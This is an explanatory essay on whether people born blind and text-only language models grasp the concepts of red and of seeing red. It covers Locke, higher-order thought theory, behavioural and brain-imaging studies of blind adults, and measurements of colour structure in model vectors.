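# Color concepts without sight in people born blind and in text-only language models

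## What does it mean to have the concept of seeing red?

People born blind have never seen a color, and neither have language models trained only on text. These models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Both can still report that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to blue. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this kind of knowledge amounts to having the concept of red. They also disagree about the concept of seeing red, which is the concept of the mental state a sighted person is in when something looks red. That concept matters to the theory of consciousness because one prominent account holds that a sensory state is conscious only when the person in it has a suitable thought about being in it.

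### Locke's blind man

In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke tells of a blind man who worked hard, with the help of books and friends, to learn what the names of light and colors meant. The man boasted that he understood what scarlet meant. When a friend asked what it was, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke uses the story to illustrate a claim about where ideas come from, but he names neither the man nor a witness, so it is poor evidence of what blind people know.

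Locke argues in An Essay Concerning Human Understanding that words cannot supply the basic materials of thought. He divides ideas into simple ones, which have no parts, and complex ones, which consist of several simple ones. A definition explains one word by several others, so it can convey a complex idea to a listener who already has the simple ideas that compose it. It cannot convey a simple idea, which has no parts to assemble. Simple ideas enter only through the sense fitted to receive them, which for colors is sight. A blind man can therefore learn from words what a statue is, because touch has given him the idea of shape, but he cannot learn what a picture is. Someone who has seen all the colors but never a rainbow can understand a rainbow from a good description, while a blind man cannot. Locke writes earlier in the Essay that a sighted child who saw only black and white until adulthood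 would have no idea of scarlet or green either.

Empiricism about concepts is the view that primitive concepts come directly from sensation and that all other concepts break down completely into primitive ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* attributes this view to Locke and David Hume. Truth, number and belief are hard to explain this way, but color is one of the most favorable cases for the view.

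Even so, Locke's conclusion that the blind man can never know what "scarlet" signifies also assumes that a word signifies an idea in the speaker's mind. Most current philosophers of mind would not accept that assumption. According to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most theories now hold that what a concept refers to depends on some relation between the thinker and things in the world. If these theories are right, the blind man's word may refer to scarlet whatever ideas he has or lacks. Locke could then claim only that no explanation could have given the man the idea of how scarlet looks.

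### Red, seeing, and seeing red

Just before the trumpet story, Locke discusses a theory of his day that light consists of many tiny globules striking the back of the eye. He argues that a blind man could master this theory and still have no idea of light as a sensation, just as someone could know everything about the shape and motion of a blade without getting the idea of pain from that knowledge. The idea of what causes a sensation is different from the idea of the sensation itself. For color, we need a finer distinction between the concepts of red, seeing, and seeing red.

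Red is a property of tomatoes, bricks and blood. A person can think of a thing as red without looking at it, as a buyer does when a dealer says over the phone that a car is red.

Seeing is a way of finding things out that works at a distance, needs light and is blocked by walls. Anyone who knows this much can work out who in a room is likely to know where the keys are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes an even thinner concept of seeing in connection with animals. It requires only following the direction of another creature's eyes. In this sense, judging that someone sees green means judging that something green is in line with their eyes, without attributing any mental state to them.

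Seeing red, as the phrase is used here, is a mental state distinct from the color red. A white wall under a red lamp looks red but is white. Verdejo (2018), in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, describes a reverse case from the philosopher Wayne Davis, in which a person wearing green sunglasses, after a period of adaptation, correctly judges things to be red although they look green. In a passage quoted in Byrne's *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, the philosopher David Rosenthal writes that a visual experience of a tomato's redness is not red in the way the tomato is. He says the experience has its own property, a mental quality, and he explains such qualities by their places in a quality space, a map of how different they are to a perceiver. Byrne denies that there are mental qualities of the kind Rosenthal describes. Whoever is right, a thought about the tomato's color is different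 from a thought about the mental state of the person looking at it.

Someone could therefore have the concepts of red and of seeing but lack the concept of seeing red. Suppose a woman knows that a tomato is red and that her friend Anna is facing it in daylight. She can conclude that Anna sees something red, but her conclusion may concern only a tomato, some light and a pair of eyes. To think about Anna's mental state, she needs at least the thought that the tomato looks some way to Anna, and that it might look that way without being that way.

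A blind person can learn from conversation that a white wall sometimes looks red, and can use that fact to explain why a sighted friend bought the wrong paint. Philosophers disagree about whether a concept learned this way is the concept of seeing red or only a stand-in for it. Some hold that there is also a phenomenal concept, a concept of what seeing red is like, which only people who have had the experience can acquire.

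### Having a concept and understanding it

Concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) puts it. To think that tomatoes are red, a person needs concepts of tomatoes and of red, and can reuse them to think that bricks are red or that this tomato is not.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about what a concept is, and whether a man born blind has the concept of red depends partly on the answer. The default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, something like words in an inner language. On this view, he has the concept of red if some representation in his mind refers to red, even if he can do little with it. Other philosophers identify concepts with abilities. Having the concept of a cat, for example, might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about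 them. By that standard he has only part of the concept of red, because he can draw the inferences but can't tell red things from others, at least by eye. Still others think concepts are abstract objects, ways of thinking of a thing that many thinkers can share. They can allow that a blind person and a sighted person both think about red but in different ways, just as people once had two concepts of Venus without realizing that both were of the same planet.

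The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept from a conception. A concept is the representation that refers to a thing, and a conception is the information a thinker draws on when thinking about that thing, which may include images and feelings as well as facts. Nobody doubts that blind and sighted people have different conceptions of red, but that does not settle whether they have different concepts of it.

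Tyler Burge's arguments have convinced most philosophers that a thinker can have a thought involving a concept without fully grasping it, according to *Incomplete understanding, deference, and the content of thought*. The standard example comes from Burge's 1979 paper "Individualism and the Mental". A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, but he also believes that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Yet he must have the concept of arthritis to have a false belief about it. Verdejo extends the point to experts. John Dalton, the founder of modern atomic theory, believed that atoms are indivisible, and we would not usually say that he had no concept of an atom.

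In Verdejo's usage, a person either has a concept or doesn't, but can understand it to different degrees, where understanding means knowing the concept's content. When people speak loosely of "partly" having a concept, they usually mean having it with partial understanding. Verdejo also assumes that, as things actually are, someone completely ignorant of the content does not have the concept.

Kent Bach, quoted in Abath's *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is* (2020), says he has no idea what understanding a concept could be over and above possessing it. Abath responds by proposing that to have the concept of arthritis is to know what arthritis is. Knowing *what* something is comes in degrees, unlike knowing *that* something is so, and Burge's patient knows in part what arthritis is. The same rewording lets us ask, without first agreeing on a theory of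 concepts, how far a person who has never seen knows what seeing red is.

Christopher Peacocke took a stricter view in the 1990s. He held that possessing a concept requires full mastery, but that a concept can be attributed to someone under weaker conditions. As Abath reports the proposal, a person can truly be said to believe that something is red if she sincerely asserts a sentence containing the word "red", knows at least that it is a color word, and defers to other speakers about its use. A blind adult easily meets these conditions. On Peacocke's account, we could then truly say that she believes tomatoes are red without settling whether she possesses the concept. Verdejo replies that neither Peacocke nor Burge explains how anyone could have a belief without having the concepts in it, and he notes that Peacocke has since come to allow possession with partial understanding.

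Verdejo seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but his examples offer only limited support in the case of color. The arthritis patient and Dalton were each wrong about something they otherwise knew a good deal about. A person who has never seen red may have no false beliefs about it, but she lacks acquaintance with how it looks. Empiricists and their opponents disagree about whether that acquaintance is central or peripheral to the concept.

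### Why a theory of consciousness needs the concept

Who has the concept of seeing red matters a good deal to the higher-order thought theory of consciousness. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, starts from an idea he considers common sense, that a mental state is conscious only if the person who has it is in some way aware of having it. Philosophers call this the transitivity principle. Higher-order thought theory adds that a person is aware of being in a state because they have a thought that they are in it, called a higher-order thought.

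When a woman looks at a ripe tomato, her visual perception of it is a first-order state, meaning a state about the world. The theory allows that this perception can occur and have effects without being conscious. Its defenders point to drivers who "come to" after miles of daydreaming and must have been seeing the road throughout. They also point to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess with remarkable accuracy whether it contains an X or an O. The woman's perception of the tomato becomes conscious when she also has a thought that she is seeing red. She can't have reached this thought by conscious inference, as a patient might conclude from a session with a psychiatrist that he is angry. The thought itself is usually not conscious, so the theory doesn't require an endless series of thoughts about thoughts.

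Fred Dretske read the evidence differently, holding that the states in blindsight may be too coarse to count as perceptions, in which case they are not examples of unconscious seeing. Other philosophers accept the transitivity principle and explain the awareness it requires as an inner sense, something like perception directed at one's own mind.

The thought version is distinctive in requiring concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes a higher-order thought as containing concepts and gives its content as "I am in mental state M". Nobody can think "I am seeing red" without some concept of seeing red. This raises the worry that a sighted person who lacked the concept would have no conscious experience of red, however good their eyes. The opposite worry arises for people who have never seen, because if they have the concept, they have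 what they need to think "I am seeing red" with no visual state for the thought to be about.

Critics have long raised the first of these worries about animals and infants, who seem to have conscious experiences but may have no concepts of mental states. Rocco Gennaro once replied that an animal without the concept of an experience of green might have the simpler concept of seeing green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this simpler concept may be only the line-of-sight concept described above. In that case, the animal's thought is not about a mental state and cannot make one conscious. If the concept is richer than that, it is hard to believe that most animals have it. Gennaro has since argued that plenty of evidence shows that animals have the richer kind of thought. Either way, not every concept of seeing is enough for the theory.

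### Blind people and text-only models

People who are congenitally blind (blind from birth) and text-only language models can both learn a great deal about color without seeing any. Researchers differ on whether to count people who can tell light from dark as congenitally blind. Text-only models are trained on text alone, without images or sound. The leading models now take images as well as text, so text-only models are mainly of interest for research. They are useful there because whatever they get right about color must have come from language.

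There is reason to expect a text-only language model to get something right about color. Such models rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the words that appear around a word can determine its meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, citing work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, reports that a model's internal space for representing words may in some cases mirror the visual relations between colors. It adds that such results do not imply that the model understands what it represents.

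The same entry defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts. Read strictly, that would deny concepts to any system that is not conscious, and so would decide the case of the text-only model without examining its grasp of color. But the entry also allows that concepts may turn out to occur in non-conscious processing, and it is better to leave that possibility open.

The main difference between the two groups is that a blind person has other senses, feels pain, moves about in a body, and has a conscious life. She has concepts of her own sensory states, so she can think of seeing red as related to the eyes roughly as hearing a trumpet is related to the ears. Locke conceded that comparison has some power. A man who is told that pineapple resembles fruits he has already tasted comes as near to its taste as the resemblance allows. Locke's blind man, who likened scarlet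 to the sound of a trumpet, was attempting something similar with a sensation from the wrong sense. A text-only model has descriptions of trumpets and scarlet but has never heard a trumpet or seen scarlet.

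## What do people born blind know about color and sight?

Experiments since the 1970s have shown that many people who have never seen can say which colors resemble which and why a stop sign is red, and that they understand words such as "peek" and "glimpse" as well as sighted people do. These findings contradict the psychologist Thomas Cutsforth, who in the 1930s called blind people's talk of colors and light "verbalisms" because he thought the words meant nothing to them, a view Locke would have shared. People born blind do have patchier knowledge of color than sighted people, though, and they don't always use it in the same way.

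Many of the experiments come from Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Its studies usually count people as congenitally blind if they have had at most minimal light perception since birth because of a problem in the eyes or optic nerve, not the brain.

### The color circle

Sighted people judge red to be similar to orange, orange to yellow, and so on through green and blue to violet, which they judge similar to red. Psychologists can turn such judgments into a map using multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that places similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart. On the map for sighted people, the colors form a circle. People can make these judgments from color names alone, so blind people can do the same task.

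In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, Marmor (1978) tested 48 college students in and around New York. Sixteen had been diagnosed as totally blind by the age of six months, sixteen had gone blind later, at an average age of about fifteen, and sixteen could see. The groups had almost the same average verbal IQ. Each student received 36 cards in print or braille, one for each possible pair of nine color names, and ranked the pairs from most to least similar. Marmor told the students to treat two colors as similar if they blend into each other.

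All three groups produced a color circle. The early-blind students' circle differed from the others only in the order of two pairs of adjacent colors: gold and yellow, and purple and violet.

Individual students varied much more. Marmor measured how much of the variation in each student's rankings their group's map explained. The figure was above 50 percent for every sighted student but for only 7 of the 16 early-blind students. Among the early-blind students, it ranged from 8 percent, for a student whose rankings showed almost no trace of the circle, to 83 percent, close to the sighted group's high of 87 percent. In all three groups, students with higher verbal IQs fit their group's map better.

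The early-blind students do not seem to have simply memorized the order of the rainbow. Five said that they had thought of the rainbow, the spectrum or a color wheel. Ten said that they had not, and their rankings yielded just as good a circle.

Using a similar task in 1975, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had found less color knowledge in six blind adults, who sorted the nine colors into a warm cluster and a cool one with hardly any order inside either. Marmor suggests that six people may have been too few to show the range of what blind people know. The published study, Shepard and Cooper's *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), again reports that every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal color vision, although some overlapped with people who were color-blind. Armin Saysani and colleagues (2018) also found more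 variation among blind people than among sighted people. After reviewing this work, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues conclude in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (2019) that people can learn the usual relations between colors without seeing them, but that seeing is a particularly efficient way to learn them. That seems right, because language makes the color circle available to blind people, but some learn much more of it than others.

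The color-blind participants in Shepard and Cooper's study produced the ordinary circle when they ranked color names. When they ranked the colors themselves, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green, because those colors look much alike to them. One participant had no color vision at all and saw only with the rods, the receptors that work in dim light, but this person's rankings of the names still came close to those of people with normal vision. Rankings of color names therefore reflect what someone knows about the relations between colors, which can differ from how the colors look to that person.

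Blind people also share many of sighted people's associations with colors. Saysani and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people to place color words on scales such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and slow to fast, and the two groups gave similar answers. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

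One experiment closely resembles Locke's story of scarlet and the trumpet. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked congenitally blind people and people with normal color vision to match tones of different pitch to named colors. The blind participants' choices varied consistently with the color and mostly resembled those of the sighted participants, so a blind person's comparison of a color to a sound need not be a private guess. But unlike the sighted participants, the blind participants did not choose different tones for red and green, even though the difference between those colors is one of the largest on the color circle.

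### Why bananas are yellow

Someone could know that red is close to orange without any idea of what color is or why things have the colors they have. In a National Eye Institute account (2021), Bedny describes the old intuition that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow and tomatoes are red and still miss any deeper understanding. Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues tested that intuition in 2021.

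Researchers ran three experiments with 20 blind and 19 sighted adults, as Barratt reports for the British Psychological Society. In the first, participants named a common color for each of 30 objects. Some objects were natural, like lemons. The rest were man-made, with colors that either serve a purpose, like a stop sign's, or are mostly a matter of taste, like a car's. Blind participants agreed with each other much less than sighted participants did about the objects' colors. Only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while every sighted participant did.

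The researchers then asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that two objects of the same kind, picked at random, would have the same color. Both groups thought that two lemons or two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars. To check whether people just assume that natural things are more uniform than man-made ones, the researchers also asked how likely it was that two people would do the same thing with an object. The answers went the other way, with people expecting others to use a car in the same way but to do various things with a leaf. Both groups were evidently thinking about color in particular, and about what makes it vary.

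With real objects, the blind participants drew a somewhat weaker contrast than the sighted ones between natural things and things like cars. This difference disappeared in the second experiment, in which participants imagined coming across invented objects on a remote island. Nobody had seen these objects or heard what color they were, so blind and sighted people alike had to work from the kind of thing each object was. Rosen's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way as Sighted People* describes the island task for a general audience.

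In the third experiment, participants explained why objects have the colors they do. Four coders sorted the explanations by type without knowing whether a blind or a sighted person had given them. The types included natural processes, the object's material, the maker's intentions, the need to be visible, and convention. One participant attributed the color of wedding dresses to symbolism or personal style, which the coders classified as both convention and taste. Blind and sighted participants gave similar kinds of explanations for the same kinds of objects.

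Kim and colleagues found that blind participants had shaky knowledge of facts about color but reasoned well about it, which is nearly the opposite of what the old intuition predicts. Bedny's group had already found gaps in blind people's knowledge of what particular animals look like.

More recently, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) found people using the same reasoning on a question that hardly anybody has been taught to answer. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, they asked 19 congenitally blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors various man-made objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of the same shape, where having many colors would help one object do its job but would be useless or distracting in the other. For example, a fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit candies with mild painkillers.

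Both groups gave more colors to the fairy tale book and the candies, and the effect was the same size in each group. To compare individuals, Hauptman and colleagues correlated each person's estimates with the averages of a separate group of 40 sighted people, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the order of the objects and 0 no agreement. The average correlation was 0.72 for sighted participants and 0.59 for blind participants. The gap was wider for the differences within each pair. On these, the blind group's averages correlated at 0.51 with those of sighted people, while two sighted groups correlated at 0.86 with each other. Asked about the fairy tale book, a sighted participant remembered that the ones at home were colorful, while a blind participant reasoned that such books are for children and that color catches a child's attention. Reasoning like this brings a person close to the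 right answer, and remembering particular books seems to help sighted people get somewhat closer.

In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, Bedny and Kim asked 20 blind and 15 sighted adults to rate how natural it sounds to call one thing redder than another. Both groups found "redder" most natural for two red mugs, less natural for a red mug and a purple one, and least natural for a red mug and a blue one. The similarity of the colors affected the sighted group's ratings more. Still, the blind participants understood that red is a category but also comes in degrees and shades into neighboring colors.

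People call blueberries blue even though the inside is pale. In *Why blueberries are blue*, Kim and Bedny described invented objects to 20 congenitally blind and 15 sighted adults. Some objects were one color outside and another inside, and others changed color between day and night. Both groups usually chose the outside or daytime color as the object's color. For objects made for use at night, they chose the nighttime color instead.

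This result is relevant to the concept of seeing red because the blind participants considered who would be looking at the object and when. The thought that a tomato looks red to somebody also involves an observer. But the participants could have answered without thinking about anyone's experience, by following the rule that a thing's color is the color of the surface people can see when they use it. That rule involves only surfaces, light and habits.

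### Knowing a color without using it

The researchers in all these experiments asked about color directly, but Andrew Connolly and colleagues (2007) tried not to mention it. They gave people the names of three objects at a time and had them pick the odd one out. The objects were fruits, vegetables and household items. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* presents this task as a test of how blind people organize everyday concepts. The researchers could use many such choices to work out which objects people treated as similar, and whether people tended to group objects of the same color together.

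Color influenced sighted people's choices among fruits and vegetables but not blind people's, as *The role of action representations in thematic object relations* summarizes the result. Not knowing the colors doesn't seem to fully explain this difference. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), all but a few of the blind participants were very accurate when Connolly and colleagues asked them to name the colors of the fruits and vegetables. A blind person may know that lemons and bananas are both yellow, yet not think of this when deciding which fruits are alike.

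Sighted people did not use color to compare the household items either, but that doesn't mean they lack a concept of color or don't know what color things in a kitchen usually are. This weakens the case that blind people know color only as a set of facts, while for sighted people a lemon's color is part of the very idea of a lemon. People use a feature when it helps with what they are doing. Color helps a sighted shopper recognize a lemon and tell whether a banana is ripe, while a blind shopper has to use smell and touch.

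Interviews with blind people fit this explanation. *Non-visual colour* (2025) reports interviews with totally blind people, some of whom had once seen, and with an achromatope, a person with no color vision. All of them knew a great deal about colors, had favorites, and associated colors with objects and emotions. They said color mattered to them because it let them take part in the sighted world and talk with sighted friends. Those who had never seen color found it more abstract than those who remembered it, and the interviewers suggest this may be why it was not very important in their personal lives.

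Connolly and colleagues' finding matters if concepts are abilities. In that case, a blind person who can name and explain a lemon's color, but doesn't group lemons with bananas because of it, lacks at least one of the abilities that go with the concept of yellow. If concepts are mental representations, the finding may show only how people use the concept.

### Looking, peeking and sparkling

A person could know all this about color and still have little idea what it is to see. The best-known evidence about blind people's understanding of sight comes from Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, who studied a blind girl called Kelli in the 1980s. When they told Kelli, then four, to look, she held out her hands. When they asked her to keep her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. She also knew that colors are properties of physical objects, and that sighted people could perceive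 them but she couldn't.

For Kelli, "look" meant exploring with the hands when it applied to her and with the eyes when it applied to her mother. In both cases, a person finds out about an object by directing some part of the body at it. Kelli also understood that people can't see an object inside a pocket. She more or less had the concept of seeing as a way of finding things out, at an age when many sighted children are still working out what other people can and can't see.

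Landau and Gleitman also asked a congenitally blind adult to define twenty verbs related to vision. She said that noticing something means perceiving and understanding it as well as seeing it, and that someone could sit in a rocking chair without noticing its color. So she distinguished between having something in view and being aware of one of its features. Alessandro Lenci and colleagues (2013) asked blind Italian speakers about the verb for "peep", and the speakers mentioned watching something secretly and not being seen.

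Definitions, however, leave out much of what people know and are hard to compare between people. Bedny and colleagues therefore used the method that had worked for color. They asked 25 blind and 22 sighted adults to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar pairs of verbs are in meaning. Sixteen of the blind participants had no light perception and nine had minimal light perception. The verbs covered sight ("peek", "stare"), touch ("stroke", "pinch"), ways of finding out that involve no particular sense ("investigate"), light ("sparkle", "glow"), sound ("buzz", "shout") and movement ("roll"). Each participant rated about two thousand pairs at home over two to four weeks. To catch anyone who had stopped paying attention, the researchers mixed in vegetable names written as verbs, such as "to carrot".

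They also collected ratings from 266 other sighted people online to test whether blind people differ from sighted people more than two groups of sighted people differ from each other. For verbs of seeing, the blind group's average ratings correlated with the online group's at 0.81, and the first sighted group's at 0.84. For verbs of light, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.91. Blind individuals agreed with the online group, and with one another, as much as sighted individuals did.

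Both groups also distinguished long, intense looks, such as stares and gawks, from quick ones, such as peeks and glances, and separated these from plain looking and seeing. Both arranged verbs of light by how bright and how steady the light is. "Flash" goes with "blaze" because both describe strong light, and with "twinkle" because both describe intermittent light.

One likely reason blind people did so much better with these verbs than with color names is that most of what distinguishes the verbs has a counterpart outside vision. A person can listen briefly or intently, and a sound can be loud or soft, steady or intermittent. Someone who has heard a bang and a hum has a good model for the difference between a flash and a glow. No sound or texture relates to others quite as red relates to orange and green, which may be why people have to learn the color circle piece by piece. If this is right,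 the success with "peek" and "sparkle" is evidence that blind people understand the structure of looking and of light, but rather little evidence that they know how anything looks.

Bedny and colleagues consider another objection, that blind participants might have rated the verbs by how often the words occur together in other people's speech, without understanding them. They think this unlikely because similarity ratings of this sort correlate with performance on other tests of conceptual knowledge, and because blind people use visual words sensibly in conversation and define them well. The researchers also cite brain scans of people reasoning about what others have seen.

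Jorie Koster-Hale, Bedny and Rebecca Saxe (2014) scanned blind and sighted adults as they followed stories about other people, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In some stories a character learned something by seeing it, and in others by hearing it. The researchers focused on the right temporo-parietal junction, a region toward the back of the brain that is active when people think about what others believe or want. In sighted adults, the pattern of activity there differed between stories about seeing and stories about hearing, and the researchers found the same difference in adults blind from birth. The American Scholar likewise describes a woman born blind as likely to come to think about other people's sight much as a sighted person would.

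A difference in this region suggests that blind adults represent seeing as a state of another person's mind, and not only as the direction of that person's eyes. This is not proof, since the same brain region can do more than one job. Also, a story in which someone sees that a friend has arrived is about what the character learns by sight, so a listener can follow it without thinking about what the character's visual experience is like.

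In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025), Hauptman, Bedny and colleagues scanned 21 congenitally blind and 22 sighted adults as they thought about words for animals and for events involving light. They report that the two groups judged verbs such as "sparkle" in the same way, but that blind people agreed with each other less than sighted people did about the similarity of different birds and of different mammals. Brain activity was similar in both groups for both kinds of word. Sight therefore made more difference to judgments about animals, which people can also hear and touch, than to judgments about light, which they can only see. Sighted people know animals partly by their shapes and markings, and there are many to learn.

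### Color in the brain

Behavior alone can't show whether blind and sighted people reach the same answers about color in the same way. When a sighted woman judges that red is closer to orange than to blue, she may be recalling what the colors look like, using the same verbal knowledge as a blind woman, or doing both.

Ella Striem-Amit, Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues (2018) studied where the brain processes words for things that only sight reveals. They scanned 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people in Beijing while the participants listened to Mandarin words and responded whenever they heard the name of a fruit. Some words, like "rainbow", "island" and "red", stood for things that blind people can't perceive, or can't perceive as a whole. The researchers matched these with words for things blind people can perceive, like "rain", "beach" and "square". An area near the front of the upper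 left temporal lobe responded more strongly to the first set in the blind participants, but equally to both sets in the sighted participants. In both blind and sighted people, the same area responds more to abstract words such as "freedom" than to words such as "cup".

Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that red is as abstract for blind people as virtue is for sighted people, but said the question is far from settled. His comparison slightly overstates what the scans show. In the blind participants, a neighboring area, lower on the side of the temporal lobe, responded more to words like "freedom" than to words like "red" and "rainbow". The researchers attributed this to a rainbow being something in the world that one could point to, unlike freedom. This evidence suggests that red, for a blind person, is a property of objects that they cannot sense, much as nobody can sense radiation.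 But the scans give only indirect evidence about red, because the researchers pooled color words with words for weather and places, and participants listening for fruit names did not need to think about color.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which sighted and blind people judged the similarity of color words during a brain scan. The experiment relied on adaptation, the tendency of a brain area to respond less when it processes similar things in succession. In sighted people, the response in a part of visual cortex involved in color vision depended on how similar the colors were. In blind people, the areas that responded this way were regions of the upper temporal lobe associated with language.

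Xiaoying Wang, Caramazza and colleagues (2020) found that blind and sighted people share one way of representing color. When participants thought about the typical colors of objects, an area at the upper front of the left temporal lobe carried information about those colors in both groups. Visual areas carried such information only in sighted people. Sighted people therefore seem to store the color of a strawberry in two forms, one that depends on having seen strawberries and one that anyone can acquire through language and reasoning.

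Differences in visual cortex between blind and sighted people must be interpreted carefully, because blindness changes what that part of the brain does. Bedny and Saxe explain in *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* that areas normally used for vision take on other functions in people born blind, including processing language. They argue that this makes the similarity between blind and sighted people's concepts more striking. Since the brain can reorganize when visual input is missing, a rigid developmental plan can't be what keeps the concepts alike.

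In these experiments, the color code in visual cortex comes closest to what Locke thought his blind man lacked. Someone who thinks concepts are built out of sensations will say that this visual code is the concept of red and that the shared code is only knowledge about red. But if concepts are distinct from conceptions, the shared code could just as well belong to a concept that blind and sighted people both have, and the visual code could be part of sighted people's richer conception of it.

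## How much of the structure of color do text-only models recover?

Experiments show that text-only language models recover the broad layout of color, including which colors are neighbors and which are warm or cool. The best evidence that a language model can match people on finer differences comes from GPT-4, whose training included images. It is therefore unclear how much of the finer structure a model can learn from text alone.

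### Comparing two tables of distances

Researchers study color in language models much as Marmor studied it in blind students. They take a list of colors and determine how far apart the model places each pair. A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors through a series of layers before it predicts the next word. Researchers who have access to these vectors can measure how far apart they are. Otherwise, they can ask the model to rate how similar two colors are, as they would ask a person.

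They then need a second table to compare with the first, which may hold people's similarity ratings or distances in a perceptual color space. The usual space is CIELAB, whose three coordinates are a color's lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Its designers chose these coordinates so that equal distances would correspond roughly to equal differences in how colors look.

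Representational similarity analysis compares the two tables by correlating them. For example, red, orange, yellow and blue make six pairs. In the table below, the CIELAB distances are between the standard computer-screen versions of these colors, and the model distances are invented.

| Pair | CIELAB distance | Rank | Model distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange–yellow | 53 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
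| red–orange | 61 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| red–yellow | 114 | 3 | 0.35 | 4 |
| red–blue | 176 | 4 | 0.32 | 3 |
| orange–blue | 199 | 5 | 0.50 | 6 |
| yellow–blue | 235 | 6 | 0.45 | 5 |

The two sets of distances are on different scales, so the analysis uses only their ranks. This imaginary model has the broad pattern right, since the two closest pairs and the two most distant pairs are the same in both columns. But every rank is off by one, and the model places red slightly closer to blue than to yellow, which might happen if people often mention red and blue together when they write about flags.

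Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, we square each difference in rank and add up the squares, which here gives 6. For n pairs, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83.

Some researchers use Kendall's tau instead. It compares the distances two at a time and counts how often their order is the same in both columns. Here the order matches in 12 of 15 cases and differs in 3, so tau is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.60. The Spearman correlation for the same data is 0.83, so a tau from one experiment can't be compared directly with a Spearman correlation from another.

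A high correlation for four colors is weak evidence that a model has recovered their structure, because there are only 24 ways to assign four names to four colors, and some of the wrong ones also score well. A high score is harder to get by chance with more colors, since 18 colors make 153 pairs and 93 colors make 4,278. Researchers can also shuffle the names many times to see what scores chance would produce.

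### Color in a model's word vectors

Much of this work goes back to Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They obtained vectors for 18 single-word English color terms from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. They compared these vectors with CIELAB using representational similarity analysis, with Kendall's tau, and a linear mapping, which tests whether one set of weighted sums can convert each word's vector into the CIELAB coordinates of its color. Because a vector contains so many numbers, some mapping will fit a few colors by chance, so they also ran controls with the colors shuffled.

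Both measures showed a significant correspondence between the vectors and CIELAB. The match was better on average for warm colors than for cool ones, which Abdou and colleagues connect with research on how efficiently languages communicate different colors. It also depended partly on how people use each word, including how much it tends to occur in set phrases. We should expect such unevenness if the structure comes from text, because people don't write about all colors equally often or in the same way. Researchers have since reported related findings for other language models, according to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026).

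The newest measurements are less favorable. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) examined five text-only models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and one model trained on both text and images. They used thousands of descriptions that people had written for particular colors, whereas Abdou and colleagues had used single words. Some were plain descriptions from ten languages, such as "dark green", and others were fanciful names from a website, such as "garden's darkest night".

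The main measure resembles representational similarity analysis and runs from about 0, for unrelated tables, to 1, for tables with the same pattern. Scores against CIELAB mostly fell between 0 and 0.2. They were highest in the first few layers and had dropped by about 80 percent by the last. Plain English descriptions that contained a basic color term, such as "red" or "green", reached between 0.31 and 0.41, depending on the model, while the rest reached no more than 0.10.

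Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn the structure of color language, which is partly the same across languages, but learn the structure of color perception only weakly. Their evidence is that a model's layout of colors described in one language matched its layout of the same colors described in another much better than either matched CIELAB. In the first layer, the between-language scores averaged between 0.56 and 0.71.

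This conclusion seems right for the descriptions they used, but the low scores partly reflect how hard those descriptions are. A sighted reader couldn't say exactly which color "garden's darkest night" stands for either, and the researchers give no human score for comparison. The drop in the later layers is also weaker evidence against the models than it may seem, because those layers prepare the choice of the next word, and the model may already have used color information that they discard. In smaller samples of the plain English descriptions, the best match in three of the five text-only models was in the vectors that the model looks up for each piece of text before it uses any context. This suggests that much of the color structure belongs to individual words like "red" and "green", which fits the earlier result of Abdou and colleagues.

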